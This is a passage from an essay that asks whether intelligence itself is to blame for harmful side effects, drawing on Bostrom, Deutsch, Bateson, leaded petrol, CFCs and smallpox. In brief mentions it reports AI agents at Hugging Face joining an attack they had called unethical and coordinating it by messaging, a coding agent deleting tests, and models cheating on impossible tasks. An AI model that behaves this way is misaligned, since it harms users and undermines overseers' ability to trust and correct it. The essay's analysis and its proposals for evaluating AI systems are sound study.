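The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can't count on intelligent systems to give up bad objectives, so we can't rely on more intelligence to fix a bad objective. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are or how hard they would be to build.

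Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it. Bostrom uses this narrow definition because it is the most useful one for predicting what a system will do.

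Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system better than people at every kind of reasoning should also be better at reasoning about whether its goals make sense. Peter Railton suspects, partly because psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits, that learning to respond to moral facts and learning to respond to other facts depend on each other. If he is right, a highly intelligent system would probably also learn some morality.

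Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to answer moral questions is different from caring about the answers. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips might write excellent papers on ethics, but it would have no reason to change its goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. If we can trust their written reasoning, the agents at Hugging Face behaved much like this when they noted that the attack was unethical and then joined it.

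People do change their deepest goals, however. Dung suggests that our final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers override the drive for food for something they care about more. His better answer is that in reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems by rewarding them, developers can choose almost any reward and train a system to earn it well. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung accepts that nobody yet knows whether training with an arbitrary reward could produce very broad abilities.

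Olle Häggström has described a more philosophical route to a moral machine. It rests on three assumptions: there are objective moral truths, an intelligent enough system would know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. If all three hold, such a system would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% leaned towards the first assumption and 41% towards the third, though Dung notes that people who hold the first are less likely to hold the third. He also thinks the argument proves less than it seems to, because the third assumption doesn't rule out a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone. It only implies that the machine's moral judgement was not sincere.

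The orthogonality thesis is also a reason not to blame intelligence. If almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of ability, then ability is not what makes a goal bad.

### Blaming ignorance

The philosopher of science Karl Popper regarded new problems as a normal product of good work. He summed up the growth of knowledge like this:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

In Popper's account, we start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, eliminate errors by testing and criticism, and arrive at a new problem. For example, a doctor has made progress if she finds the cause of a disease and then wonders why some people are resistant to it. In politics, Popper recommended changing institutions a little at a time, so that people could see what each change did and reverse the bad ones.

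His new problems are mostly questions, though, and an unanswered question need not hurt anyone. A poisoned river does.

The physicist David Deutsch went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that problems are inevitable but soluble, because people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics allow. On this view, all evils come from a lack of knowledge. People who share this outlook sometimes ask for an example of a problem that intelligence caused and more intelligence could not solve. The history of refrigerants supports their view, since chemists found replacements for CFCs, then HCFCs, then HFCs.

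This challenge is almost impossible to lose, because giving up a harmful technology may count as solving the problem, and a solution that hasn't been found may still be found later. To test the claim, we would need a deadline and a record of what people lost in the meantime. Hunters exterminated Steller's sea cow by 1768, 27 years after Europeans first described it, and later improvements in conservation have not helped that species. Similarly, taking lead out of petrol did not restore the intelligence of people who had already grown up exposed to it.

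Deutsch could answer that moral and political understanding are knowledge too. He would then count the Montreal Protocol as a discovery, like a new refrigerant. That is reasonable, but if knowledge is defined this broadly, almost every harm in the table comes from ignorance, and we still have to ask whether people lacked chemical knowledge, concern for others or an enforceable treaty.

Knowledge may also come too late. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes how farming made food more reliable and let people settle, after which they had to store goods, predict the weather and deal with waste. Solving these problems produced more knowledge, which let settlements grow and brought new difficulties, such as trading with strangers. People who understand their surroundings better can change them more, which gives them more to understand. Veitas and Weinbaum think our ability to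 model the world now lags behind the changes we make.

They don't measure the lag, but the cases give some idea of it. General Motors began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and officials took about half a century to accept how much harm it did. CFCs went into refrigerators around 1930, and chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer in 1974. By contrast, researchers are already measuring TFA while the amounts are small. Three chemicals are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the lag is growing. Changes come much faster with AI agents, and OpenAI had only weeks between the first warnings and the break-in.

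In a related argument about cities, *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) states that economic output grows roughly as N^β, where N is a city's population and β is greater than 1. If β is 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person. If higher output also speeds up the city's growth, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. A major innovation can postpone that date, but each postponement is shorter than the last, so innovations must come ever faster. This argument assumes that growth speeds up, but the world's urban population has been growing more slowly, in percentage terms, for decades.

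The most serious difficulty for Deutsch is that people must survive their mistakes to learn from them. Nielsen agrees that humanity has done surprisingly well at fixing the problems that technology creates, but he fears that someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to be separated, and that "for progress there is no cure". Von Neumann advised relying on patience, flexibility and intelligence from day to day.

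Nielsen offers his prediction as an opinion. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what people have already invented. A germ that could kill most of an unprotected population may do little harm to one that already has a vaccine. More knowledge therefore helps most when people develop the defence before the danger appears.

### Blaming divided control

Suppose that each of a hundred gardeners can give up spraying at a cost of $10 a year. Each one who stops does $50 worth of good, shared equally by the whole street. A gardener who stops alone pays $10 and gets back 50 cents. If all hundred stop, each pays $10 and gets back $50. In general, if stopping costs c and does b worth of good among n people, a person gains by stopping alone only if

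b/n > c

while the group gains whenever b > c. With only four gardeners, each would get back $12.50 from her own $10 and would have a reason to stop without any agreement. This is one reason why a couple of dozen makers of CFCs were easier to deal with than a billion motorists.

Making each gardener cleverer would not help by itself, because a clever gardener can see that stopping while the others continue would leave them worse off. Competition makes the problem worse, as it did for the ironmasters of Jevons's time and the carmakers of the 1950s.

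But people can share control without disaster. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra cow and bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had avoided this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers could watch one another and punish cheats, which is much harder to do with carbon dioxide emissions.

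Putting one authority in charge does not prevent harm either. The Soviet government controlled both the cotton farms that took water from the Aral Sea's rivers and the fishing fleets that depended on the sea. It still diverted so much water that the sea lost about nine-tenths of its area. Some Soviet experts had expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth more than the sea.

One kind of control is better divided. Robert Kehoe's mistakes about lead lasted for decades partly because his laboratory did most of the research.

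### Blaming purpose itself

In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature* (1968), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought the trouble had a deeper cause than any particular objective. He began with the governor on a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two balls swing outwards and reduce the fuel, so the engine slows again. Bodies, societies and forests contain many loops of this kind. Every species could multiply enormously, but the others hold it back. If someone kills the thrushes in a wood, other populations will change until something new, possibly starvation, stops them.

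Bateson then argues that nobody can be conscious of everything in their own mind. Reporting on any part of the mind would take additional machinery, and reporting on that machinery would take more still. Consciousness therefore gets only a small part of the mind's contents, and a person's purpose determines which part. Someone who wants an apple notices the tree, the boxes and the order in which to stack them. They see a straight line of steps to the apple and miss the loops of cause and effect those steps belong to. This did limited damage when people had only simple tools like boxes, but they can do more with pesticides and aircraft.

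Bateson's analysis fits the peatlands well, because the early farmers overlooked this kind of loop between the water and the ground. It fits lead less well, because those who made it had heard the warnings. Phillip Guddemi, in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, considers the analysis sounder than ever in light of later ecology.

His main example is the polio vaccine. He complained that doctors solved polio and moved on to cancer, so that medicine became "a bag of tricks" with little understanding of the whole body. The history of polio also supports him, though he did not mention it. The usual explanation is that large epidemics of paralysis appeared only after clean water and sewers had spread. Before that, most babies caught the virus while antibodies from their mothers still protected them. With better hygiene, children were exposed to it later, without that protection.

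But the remedy was one of the tricks he looked down on. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, and the wild virus now paralyses a few dozen a year. The oral vaccine does have a side effect, because the weakened virus in it occasionally spreads and becomes dangerous again. In most recent years it has paralysed a few hundred people, which is tiny compared with the 1988 figure.

Bateson's premises also undermine his conclusion. If no mind can take in the whole, then dreamers, poets and wise men also see only part of it. He recommended humility, and hoped that art, dreams and the best of religion would bring people closer to the whole. It is hard to see how these would have revealed chlorine in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland found it by deliberately asking what happened to CFCs in the air.

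Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) make a different criticism in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They object that the usual definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals, takes the goals as given, although someone must first decide what the problem is. They also argue that no goal can be universal, because whatever an agent does to achieve some goals will work against others. That is a good reason to expect side effects from any goal. They propose instead to study intelligence as the process by which agents and their goals take shape.

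Goals that take shape gradually aren't necessarily better, though. Some of the agents at Hugging Face started out trying to pass a test and, by exchanging messages, came to share a plan of attack.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) draws on biology to widen the definition in another way. It starts from a phrase attributed to the psychologist William James, who described intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and adds the ability to set new goals. It also describes each creature by the size of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium follows nearby sugar, while a person may try to stabilise world food prices for the next century. A creature's reach in space can differ from its reach in time. A honeybee, for example, can navigate over a long distance but plans only a short time ahead. The paper also uses the term "radius of care"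 for the range of others whose fate matters to the creature.

This usefully describes many of the cases, in which people's actions had effects beyond those they cared about. A farmer plans for a season or two, but the nitrous oxide from his field warms the climate for more than a century.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes keeping the narrow definition of intelligence as pursuing a goal well and adding wisdom as a separate quality, which a system has if it also evaluates whether anyone should pursue that goal. He wants AI systems to have a control layer that determines, before they act, how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible.

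Chang anticipates the objection that wisdom is just more intelligence, since a clever enough system would consider all this anyway. He answers that a system with a fixed goal has no reason to question it, that Bostrom's thesis separates wisdom from intelligence, and that faults such as flattery have persisted as language models have improved. The last answer is weak, because a fault can persist and still become less common.

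His examples are weaker still. In one, a man silences his back pain with pills and makes the injury worse. In another, a coding agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests that would reveal errors. But the man wants a healthy back and the programmer wants working code, so in both cases the harm defeats the goal, and better information would have prevented it. The lead industry is a clearer example of intelligence without wisdom because it achieved its goal.

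### A finding or a definition?

If intelligence includes choosing goals well, then every bad goal shows a lack of intelligence, and no harm can count against intelligence. If it means only skill at reaching given goals, a bad goal is still not the fault of intelligence. Chang uses the second definition. Someone who preferred the first could count what he calls "wisdom" as intelligence and still agree with him on the facts.

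We have to keep the objective the same, increase the ability, and see whether the harm grows to find out where the fault lies. In the Zegvelderbroek polder, steam pumps served the same aim as windmills but made the ground sink at least three times as fast. In the recommender example, optimising the proxy first raised true utility and then lowered it. Stronger language models made fewer dangerous mistakes in ToolEmu, but generally cheated more on impossible tasks. This evidence suggests that greater ability reduces harms that interfere with the objective and can increase harms that the objective ignores.

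Bateson's claim that purposeful people overlook loops can also be tested. In a study published in 1983, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked 48 people to govern a simulated town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. Many concentrated on whatever problem was most pressing and were surprised by the consequences. Those who did well were no less purposeful, but they asked more often why things happened and checked their assumptions.

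Intelligence helps people to manage a complicated system. Intelligence test scores did not predict who would govern Lohhausen well, which suggested at first that intelligence and good judgement of whole systems are separate, but later studies with clearer goals and better measurements did find a connection. A 2015 review put the average correlation between intelligence and performance at about 0.43. Squaring this gives 0.18, so test scores account for a little under a fifth of the differences in performance. The rest comes from other things, including errors of measurement.

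### A solution that went well

People chose nearly all these cases for study because something had gone wrong, which can badly mislead us about causes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions have a narrow objective and 100 have a wide one. Serious harm follows from 90 of the narrow ones and 2 of the wide ones. Then 98% of the disasters come from solutions with a narrow objective, even though 90% of such solutions do no serious harm.

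The effort to eradicate smallpox had as narrow an objective as Midgley's search for a refrigerant. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensive campaign in 1967, when there were still more than 10 million cases a year. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977.

Countries then stopped vaccinating. As a side effect, fewer people were protected against mpox, a related and usually milder disease that people can catch from animals, because the smallpox vaccine also protects against it. Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported in 2010 that mpox had become about twenty times as common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo since the 1980s, and that vaccinated people had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people. Losing that protection would directly raise the number of cases about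 fivefold at most. The rest of the increase must have other causes, such as more spread from person to person or more contact with infected animals. WHO declared international emergencies over mpox in 2022 and 2024.

Experts considered the risk of mpox before they recommended ending smallpox vaccination, and they arranged to keep watching for it. Continuing to vaccinate would also have killed people, because the old vaccine killed about one in a million first-time recipients. At that rate, vaccinating 130 million babies a year would kill about 130. Mpox has caused more than 150,000 confirmed cases worldwide since 2022 and a few hundred confirmed deaths, although many deaths in Central Africa go unconfirmed. By comparison, smallpox killed perhaps two million people in 1967 alone.

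The campaign to eradicate smallpox was safer than many narrow projects, for reasons that had little to do with wisdom. Smallpox infected only people, and nothing useful depended on it, so removing it disturbed little else. Health workers could also stop when they reached zero cases, whereas a company can always sell more petrol. One danger remains, because two laboratories still keep the virus and most people alive today have no immunity to it.

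### Disequilibrium without intelligence

Some of the largest disturbances in the history of life involved no plans. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, began to build up in the air. It was poisonous to many other microbes, and it may also have helped cause a long ice age by removing methane that kept the planet warm.

A smaller example comes from St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer there as an emergency food supply. The island had no wolves and plenty of lichen. By 1963 the herd had grown to about 6,000, an average increase of 32% a year. The reindeer ate most of the lichen, and nearly all of them died in the hard winter that followed, with a biologist counting 42 in 1966.

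Human purpose began this disaster, because people brought the reindeer to the island, but it did not drive the overgrazing that followed. Bateson described the same sequence, in which a population grows until it runs out of food and ruins the supply, and he did not need conscious purpose to explain it. Foresight could have prevented the disaster, since anyone who counted the herd in the 1950s could have shot some of the animals.

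These examples do not show that intelligence is blameless. The oxygen built up over millions of years, while people have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half in less than three centuries.

Continuous activity maintains the steady state that Bateson and many others describe as the balance of nature. A living thing takes in energy and uses it to repair itself, and it reaches equilibrium with its surroundings, in the physicist's sense, only after it dies.

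*Gaia as Solaris* (Janković, Katić and Ćirković, 2022) points out that nothing guaranteed that the feedback between early life and its planet would be stabilising. It cites Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver, who argued in 2016 that life on most planets probably dies out soon after it begins because it does not come to regulate the climate in time. Nobody can check this with only one inhabited planet to study. If they are right, the Earth's stability is another example chosen by its outcome, since nobody would be here to study an Earth whose life had died out.

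Disequilibrium is therefore not a fault in itself. A heated house in winter and a Dutch polder are both in disequilibrium. Whether it is a fault depends on who has to maintain it, whether the effort grows, and what happens if they stop.

### What to measure besides success

An assessor who tests only whether a system reaches its goal learns how much the system can change, but not what side effects it has. She can compare the results with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and record who gained and who lost. She should add up the damage as well as count the incidents.

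She can also let the system work on the problem for one hour, then ten, then a hundred, and have people who did not write the objective judge the results. If the system's score keeps rising while the judges' opinion falls, the objective has left something out. This test works even if nobody can say what is missing, but only if the judges can see the harm.

Another test is to give the system impossible or contradictory tasks. Users will sometimes set such tasks by mistake, so it matters whether the system stops, asks for help or finds a way round the rules.

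Wiener's argument is a reason to compare an agent's speed with that of its supervisors. If an agent could delete a company's records in 10 minutes and its supervisors check once a day, they could take up to 144 times as long to notice the deletion as the agent takes to finish it. The company can slow the agent down, check more often or limit what it can access.

Chang admits that wisdom has no benchmarks yet, but an assessor can at least ask his three questions about time, people and irreversible losses. The assessor should report irreversible losses separately, because an average can hide them. If an agent saves an hour on each of 99 tasks but destroys the only copy of someone's research on the hundredth, its average result may still look good.

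An evaluation should also measure the work a system leaves for other people, such as the hours of review for each hour of coding it saves. The trend matters as much as the amount, as it does with the peat and clay soils of the Netherlands.

None of this would have revealed in 1930 that CFCs endangered the ozone layer. For harms that nobody can predict, the best available measure may be how hard something would be to undo. By that measure, CFCs warranted caution from the start, because nobody could remove them from the air. Similarly, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded.
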